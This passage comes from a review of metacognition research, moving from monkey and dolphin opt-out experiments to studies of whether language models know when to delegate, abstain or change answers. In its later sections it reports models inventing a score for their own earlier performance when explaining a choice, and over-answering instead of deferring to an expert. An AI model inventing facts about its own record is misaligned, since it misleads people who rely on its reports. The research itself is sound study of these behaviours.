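The word "strength" does not make Smith's model associative either. The animal in the density example opts out whenever its impression is between about 3.5 and 6.5. Describing it as setting two confidence limits and opting out between them predicts the same choices. Smith and others later fitted both versions, each with two adjustable parameters, to one macaque's responses at 60 levels of density. The predicted rates differed from the observed rates by an average of 1.9 percentage points for the response-strength version and 1.4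 for the confidence version. Because both versions fit closely, a good fit does not show which process the monkey used.

### Removing the reward and delaying the feedback

In Smith's model, opting out has a constant strength because the animal has received rewards for it. Michael Beran and colleagues had already tried to remove such rewards in 2006. Two rhesus monkeys judged whether a screen showed more or fewer circles than a certain number. A right answer earned a pellet and a wrong one a 20-second timeout. The monkeys could opt out with a "?" response, which earned no food, hint or easy trial and only brought up the next trial. They still used it on the difficult numbers.

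Crystal and Foote reply that the "?" response saved time, which is itself a reward. As a rough calculation, suppose each trial takes 5 seconds before any timeout. On average, guessing on a hard trial earns half a pellet and takes 15 seconds. In that time, the monkey could instead skip the trial and spend 10 seconds on easier ones. If it gets 90% of those right, each takes 7 seconds on average, so it earns about 1.3 pellets. In earlier experiments, the two monkeys had also earned food for moving the joystick down, the same movement that now selected "?".

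Not all skeptics object to rewarding the opt-out. In *Reinforcement and Metacognition*, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) argue that an experiment with this reward can still demonstrate metacognition, because animals will not choose at all without suitable incentives. This seems right, since a person who can win $100 for a right answer, but gets nothing for a wrong answer or for declining, should guess even if she knows that she doesn't know.

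Smith and colleagues (2006) tried instead to hide which responses had earned which outcomes. Monkeys judged pixel density in blocks of four trials and got no feedback until the end of each block, when they received all the rewards they had earned, followed by all the timeouts. One monkey still opted out most often on densities near the middle of the scale.

The scale had 41 levels, with the middle at 21, but this monkey switched from "sparse" to "dense" at about level 16. It also opted out most at about 16, and its opt-outs as a whole lay even further toward the sparse end. When it answered at levels 17 to 20, it mostly misjudged them as dense, so those levels should have brought it the most timeouts. The monkey therefore seems to have opted out where it was undecided, not where it had been punished most. Crystal and Foote answer that a bias toward "dense" would shift both the switch and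 the opt-outs, though they need an extra adjustment to put the opt-outs in the right place.

Delayed feedback makes it harder, but not impossible, to learn which responses are risky. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and a monkey is right on 50% of hard trials and 90% of easy ones. The average outcome is then 0 for a hard trial and 0.8 for an easy one. If the monkey credits each response with the average outcome of its four-trial block, the difference shrinks to 0.2 but still favors the easy trials. Over enough blocks, the monkey could learn to avoid hard trials. In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, Le Pelley (2012) showed that a simple reinforcement learning model could account for the results of a later experiment with delayed feedback, published by Justin Couchman and colleagues in 2010.

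### Moving the response to a new task

In a transfer test, an animal has to use a response from one task in a new task without further training. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) first taught monkeys to bet on perceptual judgments, such as which of several lines was the longest. They then tested whether the monkeys could bet on their memories. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes the memory task, in which a monkey saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. After touching a picture, the monkey chose either a high-confidence icon (a risky bet) or a low-confidence icon (a safe bet). The monkeys chose high confidence more often after right answers than after errors.

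A monkey can't predict which pictures it will forget from having learned which lines are hard to compare, so this result excludes cues from particular stimuli. It doesn't exclude response time as a cue, because slow answers were associated with both errors and low bets, and a monkey that had learned to bet low after a slow answer could use the same rule in both tasks.

Crystal and Foote argue that their model also passes transfer tests, because a constant tendency to opt out is not tied to any stimulus. In a new task, the animal would still opt out whenever its tendencies to answer were weak. This explains opt-outs but not bets. Kornell's monkeys had already answered when the betting icons appeared, so the answers no longer competed with the bet. A constant tendency to bet low would have produced low bets equally often after right and wrong answers. Something about how the monkey reached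 its answer, such as its speed or the strength of its tendency to give that answer, must therefore have affected the bet. Jozefowiez and colleagues acknowledge that their payoff model may also fail to explain the bets, but note that another model without metacognition might explain them.

Some evidence counts against response time as the cue. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, monkeys showed their confidence by how long they waited for a reward. Normally, their reaction times did not predict their waiting times. But when the researchers disrupted area 46d, a part of the prefrontal cortex, the two became linked, as if the monkeys had fallen back on a cue they usually ignored. Monkeys can therefore judge their answers without using response time, though this does not show that Kornell's monkeys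 did.

An animal's use of its own hesitation as a cue may not be an alternative to metacognition. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty when choices are more difficult* notes that others can see an animal waver, but the animal also feels itself wavering. In people, such behavior contributes to reports of confidence and difficulty, so an animal that uses this cue might be doing something people do too.

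### Choosing before the test and changing the stakes

If an animal must decide whether to take a test before seeing it, it cannot be reacting to its own hesitation over the answers, and the answers cannot compete with the opt-out. This control works only if the test is completely out of sight. In a 2008 experiment, orangutans could decline before the final choice, but they could already see the test items, so Hampton doubts that they were making a judgment in advance.

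Another way to test for response competition is to vary the reward. If a strong urge to grab food stops apes from looking into tubes first, they should look less when the reward is better. According to Subias and colleagues, neither apes nor macaques showed this pattern.

*Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* reports an experiment that also varied how hard it was to look. If monkeys look out of a learned habit, making it harder should reduce looking equally whether or not they already know where the food is. Nine monkeys looked selectively. When looking was harder, five of these looked less if the location was obvious but kept looking if it was ambiguous. The difference was statistically significant in three of the five. This is evidence against a simple habit, but only for some individuals.

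Benjamin Basile and colleagues (2015) tested seven explanations with one computerized task, in which monkeys could either take a memory test immediately or see the answer again first. One explanation was that the monkeys monitored their memory. The other six were behavioral cues, rote responses, surprise at an unusual trial, response competition, a general habit of searching, and posture. Posture was a serious candidate because animals in Walter Hunter's early experiments had remembered which door hid food by keeping their bodies turned toward it. Basile's team found no support for the six alternatives. The monkeys chose to see the answer again when their memory was poor, including when the experimenters had impaired it.

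This is strong evidence that memory itself guided the choice. But Crystal and Foote's explanation was not among the six, and it also implies that monkeys will ask for help when their memory is weak.

| Control | Excludes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New stimuli or a new task | Learned avoidance of particular stimuli | Response time as a cue, or a constant tendency to opt out |
| Choosing before the test appears | Hesitation over the answers, and competition with them | Elapsed time, or the strength of a memory trace |
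| Betting after the answer | Competition between answering and opting out | Response time, or the strength behind the answer |
| No direct reward for opting out | Current payment as the reason for opting out | Past rewards and time saved |
| Delayed and rearranged feedback | Learning from the immediate outcome of each response | Learning from average outcomes over many blocks |

An experiment can combine several of these controls, and together they make learned avoidance and hesitation unlikely explanations for the best results with monkeys. But none of them rules out the possibility that the strength of a memory or perception drives the choice directly.

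### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in *Meta-cognition in animals* (2008) that first-order states, which are beliefs and desires about the world, are enough to explain these results. A second-order state is about one of the animal's own mental states. "This tone is probably low" expresses a first-order belief, while "I am not sure whether this tone is low" expresses a second-order one. Someone can take another route to avoid a rickety bridge because they believe it might collapse, without thinking about that belief.

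Near 2,100 Hz, Natua might have had a weak belief that the tone was low and an equally weak belief that it was high. Because he wanted fish, neither the low paddle nor the high one would have looked promising, and the third would have been the best choice. This explanation does not require learned associations between tones and responses, so evidence against such associations does not refute it. In later work, Carruthers and his coauthors added feelings to the explanation. An animal in an uncertain situation may become anxious, and one that lacks information may become curious. Either animal can act on its feeling without being aware of what it knows.

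Smith's group objected that Carruthers had relied on the field's oldest experiments. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) concluded in their review, *Animal Metacognition*, that associative mechanisms explain some important results poorly. Results with delayed feedback, which the group considers especially strong evidence, count against simple conditioning but only weakly against Carruthers, because a monkey that cannot tell whether a box is sparse or dense has only a weak belief about it, regardless of when it gets its reward.

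Another philosopher, Joëlle Proust, takes a middle position called procedural metacognition, in which feelings of knowing or uncertainty can guide an animal even if it has no concept of knowledge. The animal can follow a rule such as "if it cannot be remembered easily, then seek more information" without representing the rule to itself. Proust (2019) compares the animal findings with research on human metacognition, including its development in children. She and Carruthers disagree partly about what the feelings track. Carruthers thinks anxiety is a response to a risky situation, whereas Proust thinks a feeling of uncertainty reflects how well the animal's own thinking is going. In the standard tasks, both accounts predict that the animal will opt out when it is likely to fail.

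Studies of people give some support to the idea that betting does not require explicit thought about one's own mind. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* gave participants both a version of the monkeys' betting task and the usual task of stating their confidence. An additional task that required them to think about other people's minds made their stated confidence less accurate but did not affect their bets. This result is also consistent with Proust's view, since participants could have based their bets on a feeling of uncertainty. The same ambiguity arises when a language model states its confidence. A model that gives Sugeno a 60% chance of having won the Rosenblatt Award may be estimating something about the award rather than its own knowledge.

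Knowing a system's whole mechanism may not settle whether it has metamemory. In *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory in artificial neural network with neuromodulation*, researchers evolved a small neural network that could remember a pattern such as 00001 over a delay and take or decline a test on it. They could trace how the network stored the pattern and what made it decline, and they describe the mechanism as self-reference to its own memory. Someone with a stricter definition of metamemory could accept every detail of the mechanism and still deny that any part of the network represents the memory as a memory.

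### Morgan's Canon

Crystal and Foote put the burden of proof on those who claim that animals have metacognition. They appeal to Morgan's Canon, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule against attributing an animal's behavior to a higher psychological process if a lower one can explain it. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate in a way that looked insightful, but Morgan had watched him learn it gradually by trial and error. For Crystal and Foote, an explanation that uses only first-order representations is simpler, so it should be the default. If even one new result could be explained only by metacognition, they would change their minds about the older experiments as well.

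It is not obvious whether the associative or the metacognitive explanations are simpler. People and monkeys behave almost identically in some of these tasks, and people say that they opt out because they are unsure. Explaining the monkeys' behavior differently means assuming two mechanisms for the same pattern in related species. A single capacity for registering uncertainty could also explain results with tones, densities, memories and hidden food, while the associative explanations rely on different cues in different tasks. Jozefowiez and colleagues instead suggest, based on the same similarity, that if a model without metacognition explains the monkeys' behavior, it may also explain people's.

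Morgan later added that complex explanations are acceptable for species that have independently shown high intelligence. Researchers can use his rule to decide what to assume before they have evidence, but not to determine how a particular monkey makes its choice. Jozefowiez and colleagues also reject the idea that metacognition should be accepted whenever the existing associative models fail. They want a working model of metacognition that predicts the data better than competing models do.

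### What choices alone cannot show

Such a model would have to predict different choices, which is difficult. Suppose a monkey has a memory of strength s and a separate representation, m, of that strength. If m always rises with s, declining when m is too low leads to the same choices as declining when s is too low. An experimenter cannot distinguish these two rules by changing the stimuli, timing or feedback as long as m still follows s. They would need to change m without changing s, or find errors in m that are not errors in s.

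Subias and colleagues describe a metacognitive illusion in monkeys, which over- or underestimated their performance because of indirect cues such as how similar the pictures were. Smith, Coutinho and colleagues (2013) had macaques do a second task while they judged pixel density. The second task disrupted their "uncertain" responses much more than their "sparse" and "dense" ones, which is surprising if all three are the same kind of reaction to the stimulus. But a response can depend on working memory or attention without being about the monkey's own mind.

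Inactivating parts of the prefrontal cortex gives more direct evidence, because in rodents and monkeys it can change how well confidence matches accuracy without changing accuracy. *Knowing Ourselves Together* says this suggests a second-order computation, though possibly an automatic one that the animals learned through simple reinforcement. A first-order explanation is still possible, because the inactivation may have stopped the strength of a memory or perception from influencing the animal's bet.

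## Opt-out games for language models that set self-reports aside

Language models learn from text in which people describe their confidence and doubt, so a model can produce a convincing statement of uncertainty by imitation. Experimenters can avoid this problem by scoring only the model's choices, as they would with a monkey. Ackerman (2025) did this with two games in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or leaves it to a teammate. In the Second Chance Game, it has to avoid repeating an earlier answer that it cannot see.

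Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model first took an ordinary test as a baseline, to establish which questions it got right. The test used 447 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and 500 from SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers on many topics. Because these sets differ in subject and format, Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, called SimpleMC. Average baseline scores ranged from 30% to 75% on the multiple-choice questions and from 9% to 42% on the short-answer ones, so there were many questions that a model ought to delegate.

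### Answering or delegating

In the Delegate Game, Ackerman prompts the model to maximize the number of questions its team gets right. The prompt lists 50 earlier questions with the model's own answers, which aren't marked right or wrong, and shows whether its teammate got each question right. The teammate is fictional, and Ackerman sets its accuracy. Nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate's record was better, so they made some use of the list.

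The main question is whether a model delegates the particular questions it would fail. Ackerman measured this with a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two things after removing what a third can explain. With one control variable z, it is

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)).

Suppose that choosing to answer correlates at 0.4 with being right, and that both correlate at 0.5 with how easy the question looks. The partial correlation is then (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.2, so how easy the question looks accounts for half of the apparent self-knowledge.

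In the real analysis, Ackerman controlled for environmental cues, like those Natua the dolphin may have used. For GPQA these included the scientific field and a human rating of difficulty, and for SimpleQA they included the topic and the type of answer required. Ackerman also controlled for the length of the question and its share of non-alphabetic characters. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right, and used its estimate as another control.

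With these controls, the partial correlation between answering and baseline correctness never exceeded 0.3 in any model or question set. As a rough illustration, suppose a model would get half the questions right and chooses to answer half of the full set. Without the controls, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that it answers 65% of the questions it would get right and 35% of those it would get wrong. Many models had a statistically significant correlation in at least one question set, but few had one in all four. The more recent and capable models tended to do better.

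Correctness is a crude measure of what a model knows, partly because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the baseline answer, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy for four options is 2 bits if all are equally likely and about 0.24 bits if one has a 97% probability and the others have 1% each. On the multiple-choice sets, the partial correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. The baseline test and the game were separate conversations, so the link must come from something the model computes again each time it processes the question. A model has no direct access to its output probabilities, but the activations that produce them could also affect its decision to delegate.

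Entropy was less useful for models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before they answer. By the time they chose an option, nearly all the probability was on it, so there was little variation in entropy to correlate with other measures.

### Misleading cues and the team's score

Surface features often predicted delegation at least as well as correctness or entropy did. For nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation, models delegated more on the questions they were better at. Several models, for instance, tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they had scored above their own average on these. Critics suspected that the animals had learned cues from their rewards, which should lead an animal to avoid the trials it usually fails. The models seem instead to have followed general ideas about which questions are hard, whether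 or not those questions were hard for them.

Only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, delegated well enough for its team to beat both its own baseline score and the teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Beating both scores is a demanding standard because it depends on the teammate as well as on self-monitoring. If the model that keeps 65% of the questions it can answer and 35% of the rest has a teammate who is right half the time, the team scores 57.5%, better than either would do alone. With a teammate who is right 70% of the time, the same choices give 67.5%, and the model would have done better to delegate everything. A model can therefore know something about its own uncertainty and still lower the team's score by setting its threshold badly.

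When models chose to answer in the game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from those they had given at baseline, though the new prompt added nothing relevant to the question. Some apparent mistakes in delegation may therefore have been reasonable decisions about an answer that later changed.

### Versions without a teammate or an answer

Ackerman added the teammate to discourage models from relying on how hard a question looks. In a simpler "Pass Game", the model could answer for +1 or −1 point, or pass. Estimated difficulty for college-educated people predicted passing better than it predicted delegating, with an average difference in AUROC of 0.07. Delegation followed entropy slightly more closely than passing did, but this difference just missed statistical significance. The teammate seems to have reduced the models' use of surface cues without eliminating it.

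In the main game, the model's next token can be either an answer or the letter that delegates. The model could therefore delegate only because no answer is strong enough to compete with that letter, a problem called response competition. To avoid this, Ackerman used a version in which the model first chooses with a single token whether to answer or delegate, and sees the question again later if it chose to answer. The selected models generally still delegated more on questions with high baseline entropy, though the effect was smaller.

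This resembles Hampton's memory test, but it is a weaker control because the model can already see the question when it decides. The model may compute a likely answer before it produces the token, and the strength of that answer could then determine the decision directly, much as the strength of a memory trace does in Crystal and Foote's model. The variant rules out competition between the possible outputs as an explanation, but not a direct effect of answer strength.

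Some objections to the animal studies matter less here. A monkey might notice that it is answering slowly or hesitating, but a model that must reply with one token cannot. In thinking mode it can, because its written hesitation becomes part of its input. The model also gets no feedback on its answers during the game, so it cannot learn from them which questions to avoid. Any such learning must have happened in training.

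### Avoiding an answer it cannot see

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows in advance what it will say, which is different from knowing that it can answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, which is sometimes false, and has to choose a different one. The prompt doesn't include the earlier answer, so to succeed the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

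Models sometimes change their answers simply because the prompt is different. Ackerman measured this in a neutral condition, where the message said that the earlier response had been lost in transmission and asked the model to choose again. If n is the rate of change after the neutral message and g is the rate after the model hears that it was wrong, the score is

L = (g − n) / (1 − n).

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% in the game scores 0.375, and one that always changes its answer in the game scores 1. Many of the newer models scored above zero, but even the best made only about half of the changes they should have.

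A model could also raise its score without knowing its earlier answer, and Ackerman tested for three such strategies in the models that return token probabilities. If a model picked options at random, it would do no better than chance on questions it had originally got wrong, but nearly all the models did better. If it deliberately picked implausible options, it would rarely choose the one it had ranked second at baseline. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, gives figures for four models. When GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it moved to its former second choice 57% of the time on GPQA and 71% on SimpleMC, compared with about 33% for a random pick among the other three options. GPT-4o did so 44% of the time on GPQA.

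The third strategy is to make the choice noisier, which should increase entropy. Entropy rose in Grok 3 and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. A rise could mean that a model was adding noise, but the odd situation may simply have confused it. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more than in the neutral condition and passed all three tests on both question sets.

These tests also do not exclude the possibility that a model, when told an answer was wrong, rules out the option that would tempt most test-takers and takes the next best. It would then often move to its second choice without extra noise, but it would be predicting a typical respondent rather than itself. Telling the model that someone else had answered wrongly would help to separate these two kinds of prediction.

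Models also changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at baseline. If they could predict their own answers, the opposite would be expected, because confident answers should be the easiest to predict and so the easiest to avoid. Every model changed its answers well under 75% of the time, the rate it would reach by picking at random among the four options. The three OpenAI models may have some ability to anticipate their answers, but if so they use it unreliably.

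### Changing the risk of a response

Neither game varies how serious a mistake is. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) varies this in tasks where GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 choose between two labels. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Some prompts described giving the first label as high-risk, some described giving the second that way, and some mentioned no risk. Each estimate used at least 10,000 sentences.

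The analysis comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well a subject can tell two things apart from how readily it gives each response. Let HR be the share of second-label sentences that the model labels correctly, and FAR the share of first-label sentences to which it wrongly gives the second label. If z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR) and c = −½ (z(HR) + z(FAR)).

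Here d′ measures discrimination, and the criterion c is the amount of evidence the model requires before it gives the second label. A risk on the first label should lower c, and a risk on the second should raise it.

| Task | Risk condition | GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | First label risky | −0.63 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| | No risk stated | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
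| | Second label risky | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Speech or writing | First label risky | −1.21 | −0.43 | −0.27 |
| | No risk stated | −0.13 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| | Second label risky | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Missing "the" | First label risky | −1.43 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| | No risk stated | −0.03 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| | Second label risky | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

GPT-5 shifted in the right direction every time, usually by far more than the other models. For example, suppose its d′ on the speech-or-writing task is 2.3, about what it achieved there in a separate experiment. With no stated risk, it would give the second label to 90% of the second-label sentences and 15% of the others. With a risk on the first label, these figures would rise to 99% and 52%.

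A model might produce such a shift by avoiding the risky label at random, however strong the evidence was. In this example, randomly switching about 44% of its first-label responses would also bring the second figure to 52%, but the first would be only 94%, and d′ would fall to about 1.5. A stable d′ therefore suggests that the model is giving up its least certain responses first. In 23 of 27 comparisons, d′ showed no clear change. Three of the four exceptions were in GPT-5, including a 41% difference in the missing-word task, so the evidence is less clear for the model with the largest shifts.

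This result shows that choices can depend on both the evidence and the stakes. The model could produce it without representing its own uncertainty, because weak evidence about the sentence would be enough, as Carruthers argued in Natua's case. Servajean and Servajean make no claim about whether the models monitor themselves.

The result contrasts with the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which penalties of up to 100 points barely affected how often models abstained. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer also made almost no difference. The two studies used different models and questions. Caution also meant giving a safer answer under the risk prompts, but giving no answer under the penalties. Models may adjust to risk more easily when they can still give an answer.

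### Trained habits and trained knowledge

Several models in the Delegate Game rarely deferred even to a teammate with a perfect record. This was especially common among OpenAI's models and most extreme in GPT-5, which may explain its weak result. Ackerman suspects that the later training companies use to shape a chatbot's manner caused this. A low score from such a model is hard to interpret, because a subject that always answers doesn't show whether it could have chosen well. Foote and Crystal had the same problem with the five rats that almost never declined their test. Some models, including Grok 3, delegated too much instead.

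Later evidence suggests that the reluctance is widespread. *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) offered nine open models a free expert that the prompt said was always correct. The models still answered 19% to 96% of the questions themselves, depending on the model and the task. The high figures came from a reading task on which no model got more than 83% right unaided, so a model that answered 96% of those questions itself must have gotten many of them wrong.

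Training could also make a model look better at monitoring itself than it is. For example, if a developer taught a model that it is bad at organic chemistry, the model could delegate chemistry questions without assessing its own confidence. Ackerman concedes this possibility but points out that models from many companies succeed, and that they do as well on obscure facts, for which such training is unlikely. Deliberate coaching therefore probably doesn't explain all the results, but models may still have learned more generally which questions are hard for language models.

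Such knowledge can help a great deal in predicting which questions a model will get right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model to predict which questions each of them would get right on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Without seeing the answers, the two predicted Qwen's results about equally well, and Llama's too, so neither had a clear advantage in predicting itself. These models were specially trained to predict, so the models in the Delegate Game may work differently. But Ackerman's controls cover how difficult the questions are for people, not for language models. Adding other models' success on each question as a control would show how much of the correlation remains.

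The games also lack a counterpart to Hampton's trials without a picture. Ackerman compared questions a model could answer with questions it couldn't, but never changed what the model knew about a given question. No matter how many features the analysis controls for, the two groups may differ in some other way that a model can detect.

### Newer models

Ackerman presented the study at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 without adding newer models. The closest tests of newer models have different designs. In 17 of 18 combinations of model and task, Saxena and Upadhyay's nine models, without help or prompting, called a tool more often on questions they would fail than on questions they would get right. The median difference was 5.6 percentage points, which fits Ackerman's account of a real but weak ability. The figure is not corrected for how hard the questions looked, so some of the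 difference may come from surface cues.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 questions, most of which let the model keep or withdraw its answer after giving it. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal rate was 39 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and GPT-5.4's was 28 points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 97% of its answers whether or not they were right. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, though nearly all of them were correct. The models made these choices after their answers were already in the conversation, so a model could have assessed its own answer the same way it would assess anyone else's.

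One part of the battery is closer to the Delegate Game. Before answering, the model could try for full credit, ask for a hint and earn at most half, or decline and take a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each answered directly on 71 of 72 questions. Judging by its score, GPT-5.4 got about 11 of these wrong, and it would have earned more on each by taking a hint or declining. Both models were good at retracting their mistakes but hardly ever sought help in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for hints on 14% of the questions. Cacioli gave each question to each model only once, and the main score has no control for surface difficulty, so this is not a replication of Ackerman's result on newer systems.

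### What the choices imply about self-reports

A model's statements can express its uncertainty only if it has an internal signal of uncertainty. The Delegate Game provides evidence that many models have one and that it affects their choices. The game cannot show whether their statements draw on the same signal, because statements don't affect the score. It also cannot show whether saying "I'm unsure" would make a model more likely to delegate, since the model normally says nothing before it chooses.

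Ackerman made one comparison with self-reports, asking the models separately how likely they were to get each question right. In most cases, their stated confidence followed the surface cues more closely, and baseline entropy less closely, than their delegation decisions did. The two therefore seem to rest on partly different information, and delegation was often the better indicator of a model's uncertainty.

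Some models also explained their decisions when the prompt allowed it. Claude Opus 4.1 had no information about its score on the 50 earlier questions, but it sometimes made one up. In one explanation it gave itself 22% and delegated, and in others it gave itself 64% and answered. The invented score may have led to the decision, or the model may have invented the score to fit a decision it was already likely to make. Grok 3 gave its decision first, so its explanation could not have influenced the decision. In one case it made poor use of an answer it could report. It delegated the question to a teammate who had got 5 of 50 right, then named the answer it would have given, to which it had assigned a probability of 74% at baseline.

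*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a similar gap in a different game, where players must keep track of what they and a teammate know about the contents of containers. It reports that some of the weakest models failed to act on this knowledge but answered 74% of direct questions about their own knowledge correctly. A model's score in an opt-out game therefore does not prove its self-reports right or wrong. To connect self-reports with choices, researchers need to collect both on the same question, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their abstention experiments.

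## Stated confidence and the decision to abstain

Kumaran and colleagues ran their abstention experiments in four phases. In phase 1, they measured log-probability and verbal confidence in GPT-4o, Gemma 3, DeepSeek and Qwen. In phase 2, they added abstaining as a fifth option. In phase 3, they steered Gemma 3's activations, and in phase 4, they told the models the minimum confidence required to answer.

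The order matters because a fifth option takes probability away from the other four. Confidence measured with that option present would have partly reflected the decision it was meant to explain.

### Free abstention

The phase 2 prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and told the model to choose option 5 unless it saw a clearly correct one. In fact, every question had a correct answer. The team then modeled the probability of abstaining as

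P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C C + β_D D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the log-probability confidence from phase 1, and D is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right with the options shuffled. The function σ turns any number into a probability. For questions of equal difficulty, the model can be rewritten as

P(abstain) = σ((T − C) / τ),

where T is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and τ shows how gradual the change is around that point.

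For GPT-4o, the team estimated the threshold T at about 77% and τ, which sets the slope, at about 20 percentage points. With these values, GPT-4o would abstain on 73% of questions at a confidence of 57%, and on 27% at a confidence of 97%. The slope is more certain than the threshold. The paper also reports a version with confidence as the only predictor, and its coefficients (β₀ = 2.746 and β_C = −4.871) imply that GPT-4o would abstain on half the questions at a confidence of about 56%.

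Confidence predicted abstention much better than three alternatives: the question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia articles matched it, and the content and style of its wording. When one statistical model included all the predictors, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as any other. This counts against the idea that GPT-4o abstained just because questions looked obscure. But the measure of wording kept only 23% of the variation among the questions, so it could have missed a relevant cue. Even with every predictor, the statistical model's pseudo-R² was 0.139, where 0 means it does no better than predicting the average abstention rate for every question. These measures therefore leave out much of what determines whether GPT-4o abstains.

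Abstaining also did little for accuracy. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer everything and 69.1% when it could choose, although it gave up more than half of the questions. The formula that compares chosen and forced tests in Hampton's monkeys gives a rough estimate of how it would have done on the rest:

(63.7 − 0.434 × 69.1) / 0.566 ≈ 60%.

DeepSeek abstained on 82% of the questions and got 77% of the others right. By the same calculation, it would have got about 66% of the skipped questions right. Both models abstained more often when their confidence was low, but they also skipped many questions that they could have answered correctly.

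### Steering and mediation

In phase 3, the team added the steering vector to Gemma 3's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose an option. They used 500 questions that had not been used to build the vector. The added vector was at most 6% as large as the activations. Without steering, Gemma 3 abstained on about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40 of the model's 62, the strongest steering toward low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

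The vector might work by changing the model's confidence or by changing how much confidence the model needs before it answers. To separate these, the team used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through some intermediate variable. The first mediator, M₁, was the change in the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The second, M₂, was the change in how often the model would be expected to abstain at a given level of confidence. With X as the strength of the steering, the equations are

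M₁ = a₁X, M₂ = a₂X and logit P(abstain) = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂,

where the logit is the inverse of σ. The effect that passes through M₁ is a₁b₁, the effect that passes through M₂ is a₂b₂, and c′ is what remains. A separate regression on X alone gives the total effect, c.

| Path | Effect | Divided by the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through the shift in confidence (M₁) | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Through the change in the rule (M₂) | −0.22 | 26.2% |
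| Neither | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total, estimated separately | −0.82 | 100% |

The team concluded from the first two shares that steering worked mainly by shifting confidence and left the decision rule largely unchanged. But the three shares add up to 132%, so we can't say that a shift in confidence produced two-thirds of the effect and a changed rule produced one-quarter. The paper attributes the excess over 100% to the logistic function, which is not linear.

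### Instructed thresholds

In phase 4, the team prompted the model to privately rate, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be right. The model was to answer if this rating was above a threshold and otherwise choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. The team varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

A model that followed this instruction exactly, with accurate confidence, would switch to abstaining when the threshold passed its confidence. The team fitted a more general rule, in which the threshold at which a model abstains half the time is

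T₅₀ = shift + scale × C.

Following the instruction exactly would mean a shift of 0 and a scale of 1.

| Model | Halfway point in free abstention | Scale | Shift | T₅₀ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Qwen | 68% | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek | 74% | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 | 38% | 0.66 | 1.0 | 54% |

Only DeepSeek came close to following the rule it was given. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time even if the prompt required only 46% confidence. In the fitted model, its abstention rate at 80% confidence rises only gradually, from 18% with a threshold of 0% to 85% with a threshold of 100%.

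All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and at each threshold they abstained more on questions where their phase 1 confidence had been low. The team takes this to mean that the models compare their confidence with the threshold. The same pattern would appear if a high number in the prompt made a model generally more cautious and low confidence separately made it more likely to abstain. The equation adds the two influences together, so a good fit does not show that the models compared them. GPT-4o's scale of 1.80 fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

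The results also depend on the choice of models and prompts. Gemma 3 hardly responded to the wording that worked for GPT-4o, so the team tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. The team excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in phase 2. The small open models that Moon tested barely reacted to a required level of confidence, so the sensitivity to thresholds in phase 4 may not be typical.

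### How much of the steering result follows by construction

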